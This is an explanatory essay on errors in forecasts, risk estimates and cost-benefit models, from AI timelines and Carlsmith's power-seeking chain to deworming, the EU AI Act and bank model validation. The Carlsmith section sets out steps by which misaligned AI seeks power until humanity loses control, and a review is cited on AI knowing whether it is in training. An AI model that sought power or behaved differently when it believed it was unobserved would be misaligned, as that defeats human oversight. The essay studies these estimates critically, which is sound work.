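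Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, arguing that evolution and engineers design things so differently that the computation in a brain is no guide to the computation an AI needs. He also expected that if the existing approach was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find a new one long before then. Alexander answers that no such change has occurred and that progress has stayed smooth and measurable, though he grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates. Alexander's defense of the strange anchors supports the result better than the method. He says they did little harm because the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and because a model that keeps only the brain anchor with tasks of hours to days gives almost the same date.

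David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422* (2026), makes a narrower objection. Cotra had estimated that AI in 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this largely on how other machines compare with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020, so they would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. If algorithms triple in efficiency every year, they improve by more than nine orders of magnitude in 20 years, so the same estimate cannot be right at both the start and the end of that period. This is a specification error in the starting point, and correcting the growth rate does not fix it.

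Forecasters may also have chosen the model's inputs to fit a date they already believed. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, recalls in Yudkowsky's thread that he put inputs he found more plausible into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, its users should admit that "the intuition comes first". Kokotajlo denied doing this himself and said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but he accepted that people tend to fit models to their beliefs.

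Cotra's spreadsheet left room for tuning, and her adjustment to the rate of algorithmic progress moved the forecast to a later date, which was then the more respectable answer. But she published the adjustment and invited readers to change it. Open Philanthropy also did not suppress earlier dates. An engineer who worked on Davidson's model reports that its basic argument was in place by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT made short timelines respectable.

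Outside reviewers might not have corrected the bias, because many of them argued for later dates. Trent Kannegieter's review of Davidson's report gave five arguments for longer timelines. Yudkowsky says that when Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that challenged its views, all the prize money went to entries arguing for later dates or lower risk.

### Whether the miss changed decisions

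Yudkowsky believes that the 30-year median, together with low estimates of the danger, determined which AI safety work Open Philanthropy funded. People who worked there or knew its staff disagree. The person who oversaw its AI work until 2022 wrote that a 10% to 50% chance of such AI by 2036 "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action". He also wrote that he had asked what to fund if only three, five or ten years remained. If that is accurate, the error was not decisive for those grants, because correcting the median would have changed little. It could still have been decisive for a student who expected a 30-year career before AI mattered.

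Some participants in the thread dispute that the forecast failed. One still puts the median for transformative AI, by Cotra's definition, at around 2045. Another compares Cotra's forecast with Yudkowsky's own even-odds bet, made in 2017, that AI would kill everyone by 2030. This commenter thinks Cotra's forecast will prove better if AI able to replace humanity arrives after 2037.

### Grading AI 2027

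AI 2027 made predictions for specific months, so the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, could begin scoring it within a year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses most results as a pace, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. The project put the overall pace for 2025 at about 0.65.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
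|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the results are combined. The mean of the 15 individual predictions is 0.75 and the median is 0.84. The authors prefer to average by category, because seven of the 15 concern compute. They judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 accurate, including its account of early AI agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

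Two of the low scores are due more to the forecasters' mistakes than to the pace of AI. Time horizons grew about as fast as in a typical simulation in which AI automates coding in March 2027 (1.04 times the pace), but about a third slower than in the chart on the scenario's website (0.66 times the pace), which was drawn incorrectly.

The other low score is for how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. The authors now think their starting value for early 2025 was too high, and that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what they had assumed for the start of the year. The best evidence against the starting value was METR's experiment on programmers, which found that AI tools slowed them down. AI Futures Project points out that this experiment had not yet appeared when the scenario came out.

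By August 2026, AI Futures Project's estimate of the pace had risen to between 0.7 and 0.9. The two grades are not directly comparable, because the second left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions. Removing SWE-bench raised the average, since scores had risen by only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Removing compute probably lowered it, since compute had been mostly on schedule.

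For 2026, the authors consider the scenario's section on coding automation very accurate and its "China Wakes Up" section largely a miss, since there is no sign that the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects. The scenario put the best Chinese models about six months behind, and one index of capabilities suggests seven. American companies are less secure than it predicted. The largest miss was on how much the public cares about AI, which hardly changed in a survey.

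The authors chose the metrics and graded themselves, though they published the spreadsheet. More fundamentally, the scenario's most controversial claims are about what happens after AI automates coding, and they can't be tested before then. At 0.65 times the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 once the authors allow for slower growth in compute and staff. These dates assume that the scenario is wrong only about timing.

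The scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades the 2024 essay of the same name, which predicted that AI would reach human level by 2027. Two years on, it finds three major predictions on track, four still open or too early to judge, and one clearly wrong, which was that openly released models would fade.

### Which errors hindsight can find

Comparisons with later data have found wrong growth rates, wrong starting values and misleading summaries, but no new mistakes in formulas or code. The older models may still contain such mistakes, because Crox and Alexander compared inputs with measurements and did not audit Cotra's program. This kind of comparison would also reveal a mechanical error only if it were very large. The worst known bug in the AI 2027 timelines model moved its date by nine months, and a shift that size would be undetectable in a forecast that missed by a decade or two.

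Wrong inputs are easier to find because forecasters can check each one long before the forecast date. Thirty years before Cotra's median date of 2052, Hobbhahn used two more years of data to conclude that her estimate of algorithmic progress was too low. Cotra made this check possible by publishing each growth rate separately instead of only the final date.

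## Errors in risk estimates and cost-benefit analyses

Hobbhahn could check Cotra's growth rates decades before her forecast date. Readers cannot check an estimated 1% chance of catastrophe in the same way, because it is consistent with a disaster either happening or not happening. They have to judge how likely the argument behind the estimate is to be wrong, and how high the risk would be if it is wrong.

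### Allowing for a faulty argument

A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance on the condition that its own argument holds. Ord and colleagues express this as a formula, in which *X* means that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the argument is sound:

> P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report estimates a risk at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the report's argument is flawed, and would put the risk at one in a thousand if it were. The reader should then put the overall risk at about 11 in a million, of which about 1 in a million comes from the case where the argument is sound and 10 in a million from the case where it is flawed.

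The formula changes a mid-range estimate much less. If a report estimates 10%, with a 30% chance of a flaw and a 5% risk if there is one, the result is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 5% = 8.5%. Estimates close to certainty behave like very low ones, except that error pulls them down:

| | Very safe | Mid-range | Nearly certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 1 in a million | 10% | 99% |
| Chance that the argument is flawed | 1% | 30% | 20% |
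| Risk if it is flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10% |
| Adjusted estimate | 11 in a million | 8.5% | 81% |

The mid-range estimate is stable partly because the example assumes a similar risk if the argument fails. With a 30% chance of a flaw, the adjusted figure could range from 7% to 37%, depending on the risk assumed in that case. But even 37% is less than four times the published estimate, whereas a 1% chance of a flaw could in principle raise the one-in-a-million estimate 10,000-fold.

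Most published estimates of AI risk are mid-range. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, describes the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster as "very far from tiny". The formula is therefore a stronger objection to a claim that an AI system is almost perfectly safe than to a risk estimate of 10%.

### How often safety arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on P(not *A*), the probability that an argument is unsound, in error rates from science and medicine. Biomedical journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff got about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though the arithmetic was simple and lives depended on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*,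 about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues knew of no reliable statistics on how often risk assessments themselves fail.

Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, some people feared that it could create "strange matter", which might convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. They reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and that stars would explode far more often if those collisions were dangerous.

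The argument has about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%. Even with a risk of disaster of only one in a million if the argument were flawed, the possibility of error would add 3 in a billion to the total risk, more than the physicists' whole estimate.

In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument, which was that Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be here to observe Earth's destruction. They repaired the argument with data on when planets formed and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The gap was a specification error but not a decisive one, because the repaired argument supported the same conclusion more strongly.

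For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues used the formula to calculate how low the risk would have to be if the safety argument were flawed. If society tolerates at most 1,000 expected deaths and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the total risk must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 is flawed, the probability of disaster when the argument is flawed must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

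The method is weakest here because the formula identifies the number the two sides disagree about but can't be used to estimate it. A physicist could reply that an error in a safety paper does not make exotic physics more likely, and that the risk would remain far below 0.15% without the paper.

Independent arguments reduce the chance that a single error will invalidate a risk estimate. The CERN safety case had three: any black holes produced should evaporate, any that did not should keep an electric charge that would reveal them in cosmic-ray data, and any that neither evaporated nor kept a charge should either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. All three arguments have to fail for there to be a danger. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists behind this case has spoken of a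 probability below 10^−40, and human reasoning is not reliable enough to support a number that small.

Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and a one-in-a-billion estimate should be taken at face value, but a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million, the average is about one in 10 million, or 100 times the original estimate.

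### Chains of probabilities

In AI, the best-known chain of probabilities comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in 2021, estimates the chance that AI systems will seize power from humanity by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building capable, planning AI systems with strategic awareness becomes feasible | 65% |
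| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in highly damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

Small changes to the six probabilities compound when they are multiplied together. Raising each one by 10 percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives about 13%, which is about two and a half times the original estimate. Lowering each one by 10 points gives 1.6%. Few people could defend 40% for a single step against somebody who said 50%.

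Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each of six probabilities is off by a factor of 1.2, their product is off by a factor of 3 when all the errors go the same way, but typically by only about 1.6 when their directions are random. Carlsmith's tests with low and high values gave results from about 1% to 40%. Drawing the values at random narrowed the range somewhat, but he noted that this method misses some correlations. Someone who is too optimistic about one step is likely to be too optimistic about the next.

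In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15%, for instance from 40% to 46%, doubles the result. The revision is well within the range he had tested, so it shows how imprecise the 5% was, but not that the original model contained an error.

### Whether chains push the answer down or up

Yudkowsky argues that splitting a risk into a long chain of steps makes it look too small, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to estimate each step's probability without fully imagining that all the earlier steps have happened. In an invented example, two steps each seem 50% likely, but both depend on whether AI is hard or easy to control, which are equally likely. Each step has an 80% chance if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives a 25% chance that both steps happen,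 but the correct answer is the average of 64% and 4%, or 34%. If the first step happens, AI is more likely to be hard to control, which makes the second step more likely.

A chain of conditional probabilities also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith left out cases where AI helps people do harm, and forms of misalignment that don't involve seeking power. His 5% estimate therefore doesn't cover all existential risk from AI, and reporting it as if it did would be an error.

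Multiplying a chain of probabilities can also make a risk look too large. A modeller may overlook a necessary step. Adding one with a probability of 70% would lower Carlsmith's result from about 5% to 3.6%. People also hesitate to give very low probabilities to steps they know little about, so they may give 20% to a step whose probability should be 2%.

How an author divides the argument into steps is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much of the same material as Carlsmith but uses a different list of claims, including a separate one that AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. To test whether the number of steps affected his estimate, Carlsmith reduced his argument from six steps to three and again got about 5%. He did not think this protected much against bias, because he was already used to thinking in six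 steps. The test would be more informative if different people estimated each version without having seen the other.

### A health estimate that was off by a factor of 100

Cost-benefit analyses are easier to check than probabilities of extinction because more of their inputs are measurable. A few years before the Reinhart and Rogoff affair, the charity evaluator GiveWell investigated why treating children for intestinal worms appeared so cost-effective. DCP2, a major report funded by the Gates Foundation on health priorities in developing countries, put the cost at $3.41 per year of healthy life, which made deworming the second most cost-effective intervention in global health. The relevant chapter had 18 authors, and *The Lancet* and other publications published the figure.

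As GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* recounts, obtaining the spreadsheet took months of correspondence with six scholars. It contained five errors, and correcting them raised the cost to $326.43. Nearly all of the supposed benefit came from a single symptom, mental impairment due to one kind of roundworm. Three of the errors inflated that symptom:

- The spreadsheet treated children at risk of impairment as if they all had it, although only 5% of them did.
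- It applied a number of cases per million children to a group of about 209,000, which overstated them almost fivefold.
- It gave the impairment a severity of 0.463, on a scale where 1 is death, instead of 0.024. The source had swapped the severity of two symptoms.

| | Used | Correct | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of children impaired | 22% | 0.23% | 96 |
| Severity | 0.463 | 0.024 | 19 |

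Together these errors overstated the burden of the symptom about 1,850-fold. The total was off by less because it included other symptoms. In the terms used for AI models, the population mix-up is a mechanical error and the swapped severity is an input error. A later edition repeated the severity error from a 1996 publication, even though staff at the World Health Organization had noticed it and corrected their own spreadsheet.

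A comparison with another published figure revealed the problem. If 22% of Latin American children aged 5 to 14 had an impairment this severe, they would lose 11.2 million years of healthy life annually, but the official figure for all symptoms of this worm in that group was 31,000.

The errors were decisive for the ranking but not for GiveWell's view that deworming was highly promising. The corrected figure put deworming roughly level with treating drug-resistant tuberculosis. That figure was too high because DCP2 had deliberately left out long-term effects, and GiveWell's own best estimate was $30 to $80. The published cost was 9 to 23 times too low against that range, compared with 100 times against the corrected figure.

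DCP2 also understated the cost of another deworming treatment by a factor of 100, listing it as $3.36 to $6.92 instead of $336 to $692. The correct figures appeared elsewhere in the report, so this was a reporting error.

GiveWell overlooked one of the five errors when it first wrote to the spreadsheet's creator, and its attempt to add long-term effects was substantially wrong. GiveWell (2013) reported that an outsider who later worked through the calculations found a couple of further, smaller spreadsheet errors. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* then challenged a structural assumption in GiveWell's own model, that the economic benefits of deworming last for 40 years without declining. The institute argued that data from the main study contradicted this. If the benefits shrank by a hypothetical 5% a year, their total over 40 years would be less than half as large before discounting.

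GiveWell could not tell whether DCP2's other estimates had similar errors, because it obtained enough information to check the details only for deworming.

### The €31 billion bill for the EU's AI Act

In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) estimated that the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed three months earlier, would cost €31 billion over five years. He wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. His estimate drew on a study that the Commission had ordered from a group including the Brussels think tank CEPS. That study found that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system.

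CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) accused the Center of misusing the 17% figure. Mueller had apparently multiplied it by all expected spending on AI, although the main obligations apply only to systems the law classes as high-risk. CEPS assumed that these make up 10% of the total, and the Commission expected 5% to 15%. The 17% was also a maximum for companies that did none of the required work already. Most companies, for example, test their products for accuracy even without a law.

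Mueller replied that the Commission's 10% was arbitrary and that up to 35% of the European economy was in sectors with high-risk uses. Even that share does not yield €31 billion:

| Share of AI spending that bears the full 17% | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 100% (the original calculation) | €31 billion |
| 35% (Mueller's defence) | €11 billion |
| 15% (top of the Commission's range) | €4.7 billion |
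| 10% (CEPS) | €3.1 billion |
| 5% (bottom of the range) | €1.6 billion |

The 35% also counts whole sectors, whereas the proposal covered only particular uses within them. In education, it covered systems that grade students or decide who is admitted, but not every use of AI in a school. Mueller said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that the debate depended on the fraction of systems classed as high-risk, but his headline figure in effect set this fraction at 100%.

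Applying the percentage to all spending was a clear error, and it was decisive for anyone who relied on the total. The choice between 5%, 10% and 15% is ordinary uncertainty. Mueller made a better point about the costs that companies supposedly bear anyway. He argued that if companies already do what the law requires, it is less clear why they need the law. Supporters who leave those costs out make the law look cheaper, but they should then also claim smaller benefits.

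A similar dispute concerned the cost to small firms. The Center warned in a press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, that a typical small or medium-sized firm using a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. CEPS thought this figure was probably the sum of its own highest estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, and a yearly maintenance cost of €71,400. A company pays the whole sum only if it starts without a quality management system.

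CEPS was defending its own work, so its reply was not an independent check, although anyone can repeat the multiplication. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson examined both the Commission's analysis and the Center's criticism as outsiders. They focused on costs to individual organisations and left the effect on the whole economy for later.

In March 2026, after the €31 billion total had been rebutted, the head of a technology trade association used it in the headline of an opinion piece, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). The article never explains the figure, and it estimates the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year. It also repeats, without a source, the claim of a 20% fall in AI investment.

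### What existential-risk sums leave out

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* that calculations of the value of reducing extinction risk commonly overstate it by orders of magnitude. One widely cited calculation of this kind, by Bostrom, assumes that Earth could support 10^16 future human lives over the next billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

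The first mistake concerns the period that the risk covers. Bostrom's calculation requires humanity's chance of surviving the entire billion years to rise by a millionth of a percentage point. For that chance to be even a millionth of a percent, the risk of extinction must average less than two in a million per century. An action that makes only the present century slightly safer does not raise the chance of surviving the full period by the required amount.

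The second is to ignore background risk, meaning all the other dangers that people will face later. Suppose that every century carries the same risk of extinction *r*, and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. Then

> expected value of the future = *v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*
>
> value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* = *f* × *v*

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century, whether *r* is 2% or 20%. A higher risk leaves more to cut, but it also shortens the future that the cut protects, and the two effects cancel out. In this model, people who think extinction is likely have no more reason to spend money on preventing it than people who think it unlikely.

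The third mistake is to assume that the population will stay near the maximum Earth can support. If birth rates keep it far below that, fewer future lives are at stake.

Defenders of work on existential risk answer that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which better technology and institutions will make extinction very unlikely. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 20 centuries, compared with 0.1 centuries if the risk stays at 20%. Thorstad doubts that anyone has good grounds to expect such a large and lasting fall in risk. But even a 1% probability of the time of perils, with 99% on constant risk, raises the value to 0.3 centuries, three times the value under constant risk alone.

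The 1% in this reply is also a guess, and nearly all the added value depends on it. Thorstad identifies specification errors in calculations that ignore background risk, but does not establish how large the correct value is.

Another answer is to leave distant generations out of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. If they are right, the errors Thorstad identifies are not decisive for that policy, because the benefit to people alive today would be enough to justify it.

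### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones begins with a rough calculation. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, this comes to about 5% of GDP a year.

Jones then builds a model in which three quantities matter most: the size of the risk, the value of a life, and how much risk each dollar removes. His baseline is a 1% risk of extinction over a decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. In his March 2025 draft, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%.

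These results conflict with the model's inputs. Spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. The first dollars reduce risk more than later ones, but even at their rate, a year's GDP would buy a reduction worth only about $35,000 per person, so no amount of spending is worth its cost at the baseline.

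The error seems to come from confusing years with decades. After adjusting for the ten-year wait, the model sets the value of a person's remaining life at about 122 times one year's consumption. It compares this with the cost of giving up a share of income in each of ten years, but counts that cost as if it fell in only one year. The rough calculation at the start of the paper does spread the amount over the years. Solving the draft's equation with 122 reproduces the 15.8%, while using 12.2, the same value measured in decades of consumption, gives zero.

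| Risk of extinction | Best share of GDP, original units | Best share of GDP, corrected units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

The correction is decisive for the baseline. It also overturns Jones's broader claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the cases he considered. His random draws used risks between 0% and 2%, and with corrected units, spending anything is worthwhile in fewer than one in five of them. Jones repeats the claim in the abstract of the later book-chapter version.

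Someone who thinks the risk is higher can still support the policy. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, optimal spending in the corrected model is still 8.3% of GDP, far more than the 1% he defends. Counting the welfare of future generations would raise the amount further.

Nobody knows what the share should be, but readers can see the mistake by comparing $25,000 with $85,000, without using the model's equations.

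### Growth and longevity against extinction

Jones's model assumes that advanced AI will arrive, while other models weigh its benefits against the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth, and finds that the planner would still pay a remarkable amount to reduce the risk. By contrast, Jones reports that in his earlier work, fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers mortality. Including medical progress in a model can therefore reverse its conclusion about whether the risk is worth taking.

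In Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), medical progress is nearly the whole case for going ahead. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everybody's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately therefore raises average life expectancy as long as

> (1 − chance that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40

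which holds for any risk below 97%. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest risk that still raises the average |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 100 years | 60% |
| 60 years | 33% |

Bostrom does not present 97% as an acceptable risk. His fuller models allow AI to become safer over time, which often makes waiting worthwhile, and he says that the analysis does not support any particular policy. He deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist.

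Critics in the comments attributed the result mainly to that restriction. One rebuilt the model in code and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch time for people alive today is about 9 years away, when the risk is 32%. Giving up a tenth of the resulting life expectancy lets them wait about 22 years, until the risk is 16%.

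This is one of the few AI cost-benefit models that an outsider has rebuilt. The commenter who rebuilt it found only a small error in one table. The larger disagreement is about values, which checking the code cannot resolve. Other commenters said the model omits some options, such as extending life through ordinary biotechnology. Bostrom tests how longer lives without superintelligence would change the best launch date, but one critic objected that he never estimates how likely such life extension is.

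### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyber-risk models multiply smaller and more familiar quantities:

> expected harm = number of attackers × attacks by each × chance of success × damage per success

AI can raise all four factors. Raising each by 20% roughly doubles the harm, and raising each by 50% increases it fivefold. A modest disagreement about how much AI raises each factor therefore leads to a large disagreement about the total harm.

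Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI published nine such models in December 2025, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They divided attacks into steps and asked how an AI system's score on hacking benchmarks would translate into more attackers or more success. Human experts gave some of the answers, and language models playing the role of experts gave the rest. A simulation then combined thousands of random draws from these answers.

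Rerunning the cyber risk simulation would test its arithmetic but not its most important input, the link between benchmark scores and real attacks. Agreement between simulated experts is also weak evidence, because they may share training data and mistakes. Unlike extinction models, cyber models predict frequent events. Insurers and police record successful attacks, so researchers could use their data to check within a few years whether the predicted increases were roughly right.

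### The estimate of Anthropic's training delay

The AI Futures Project estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay at only 2 to 3 days because its simulation postpones one training run while research continues. Lifland points out that in the same model, if developers waited 14 days before using each new system for AI research throughout the takeoff, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

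Gould and Bostock found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. This is close to Lifland's estimate of four weeks for a somewhat earlier milestone, as expected, because both used the same model. They attribute the modest effect to researchers continuing to work with the previous system, which is only slightly weaker. If each new system were much better than the last, the same wait would cause a longer delay.

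The likely size of an error in the estimated delay depends on whether the estimate is too high or too low. The true delay cannot be much less than 2 days. If everything else at the company goes on as before, it can hardly be more than six weeks, which is how long Anthropic postponed the run. Anyone who hoped for an extra year can therefore reject the measure as insufficient without trusting the simulation.

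Ord's reasoning applies here too, because the estimate is close to one end of its possible range. Suppose a reader thinks the model's estimate of 2.5 days has an 80% chance of being right and a 20% chance of missing something that makes the true delay three weeks. The expected delay is then 6.2 days, and two-thirds of that comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment and safety. An estimate of the training delay alone leaves out this shift, which could slow the company for much longer than six weeks.

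## How banks and governments validate models

Volunteers have done most of the outside checking of AI forecasts, but they can't make anyone act on what they find. Bank supervisors expect large banks to have important models tested by people who can stop the models from being used. Lenders to big infrastructure projects usually want the financial model audited before they commit money, and the British government has spent more than a decade trying to get its departments to check their models. There is plenty of evidence about how well organisations follow these rules, but much less about whether following them prevents decisive errors.

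### What bank supervisors expect

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set the pattern for American banks with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. It defines a model broadly, as any method that applies theories and assumptions to turn inputs into quantitative estimates. A method counts even if all its inputs are expert judgement, so a chain of guessed probabilities like Carlsmith's would qualify.

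Their main principle is "effective challenge", which means criticism from informed people who have a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to get them fixed. These people should not have built the model or have a stake in whether it passes. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank should stop using the model or restrict it tightly until the developers fix them. If the developers can't, the bank should reject the model. Banks should also review every model at least once a year and validate it again after any material change.

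The regulators did not want banks to rely on complaints from a model's users, because users seldom challenge a result that benefits them.

Validation under SR 11-7 combines several checks, which reveal different kinds of error:

| Check | What the validator does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process verification | Tests code, data feeds and reports | Mechanical and reporting errors | A wrong curve, correctly calculated |
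| Review of conceptual soundness | Examines the theory, data and judgements behind the model | Specification and input errors | A slip in the code |
| Sensitivity analysis | Varies the inputs | Unstable structure, and the inputs that matter most | A factor that the model leaves out |
| Benchmarking | Compares the model with another one | Errors that the other model does not share | Errors common to both |
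| Back-testing | Compares forecasts with what happened | Any error large enough to show in the results | Errors that matter only in new conditions |

Back-testing is the only one of these checks that compares a model's forecasts directly with actual outcomes, but it takes time. For models with long horizons, the regulators advise adding early-warning measures that cover shorter periods, but they insist that these do not replace a back-test.

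Britain's version came later and is more detailed. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. It applies to firms with permission to calculate capital requirements using internal models. Each firm must name a senior manager who is accountable for its whole system for managing model risk.

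SS1/23 begins with an inventory of every model a firm uses, is developing or has retired. Each entry gives the model's purpose, assumptions, known limitations and validation findings, and names the people responsible for validating it. It also gives the range of conditions in which the firm expects the model to work. The PRA wants firms to assume that a model becomes riskier when they extrapolate beyond the data used to fit it.

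Firms then sort their models into tiers by importance and complexity, and the tier determines how thoroughly and how often validators test a model. Someone independent must reassess the tier, because a developer could otherwise avoid a thorough review by rating a model as unimportant. Firms must also show important results with and without any adjustments they made by judgement after running the model, so that readers can see how much of each result came from the model.

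Most of what the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has published about results concerns compliance. In *UK deposit takers 2026 priorities*, more than a year and a half after the rules took effect, its supervisors urged firms with shortcomings in this area to prioritise fixing them. The PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* extended the same standard to how these firms assess their stress-test models. Neither document measures whether banks that comply make fewer errors.

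There is also some evidence that models can become unsuitable even when banks comply well with the rules. A&O Shearman's *UK PRA issues Dear CFO letter on IFRS 9 expected credit losses* (2025) reports that the PRA still considered model risk elevated, because banks now face different credit risks from those their models were built to capture. A validator could have been right to approve such a model a few years earlier.

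### Looser American guidance

On 17 April 2026, American regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes SR 26-2 as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators kept effective challenge, validation and comparison with outcomes, but relaxed several details. The table compares the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which contains the new text, with the two earlier documents.

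| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SS1/23 (UK, 2023) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of validators | Judged by actions and outcomes | Separate reporting lines | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model's tier | Depends on the model's purpose, method and changes |
| Use before validation | If validation is not feasible, with other controls | Temporary exceptions possible | Also possible for an urgent business need, with extra care |
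| Spreadsheets | "Particularly prone to model risk" | Complex calculations may need model controls even if they are not models | Simple arithmetic does not count as a model |

SR 26-2 is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It excludes generative AI because the regulators consider it too new and fast-changing.

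The regulators cite fifteen years of supervisory experience but give no figures for errors found or losses avoided, so the change is not evidence of whether the stricter rules worked. Excluding simple arithmetic carries a risk, because a mechanical error in a simple calculation can feed into a sophisticated model, as happened in one of the best-known failures in banking.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. Its Chief Investment Office had built such large positions in London that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. In early 2013, JPMorgan's internal task force and a US Senate subcommittee each published an inquiry that examined the model the office used to measure its risk.

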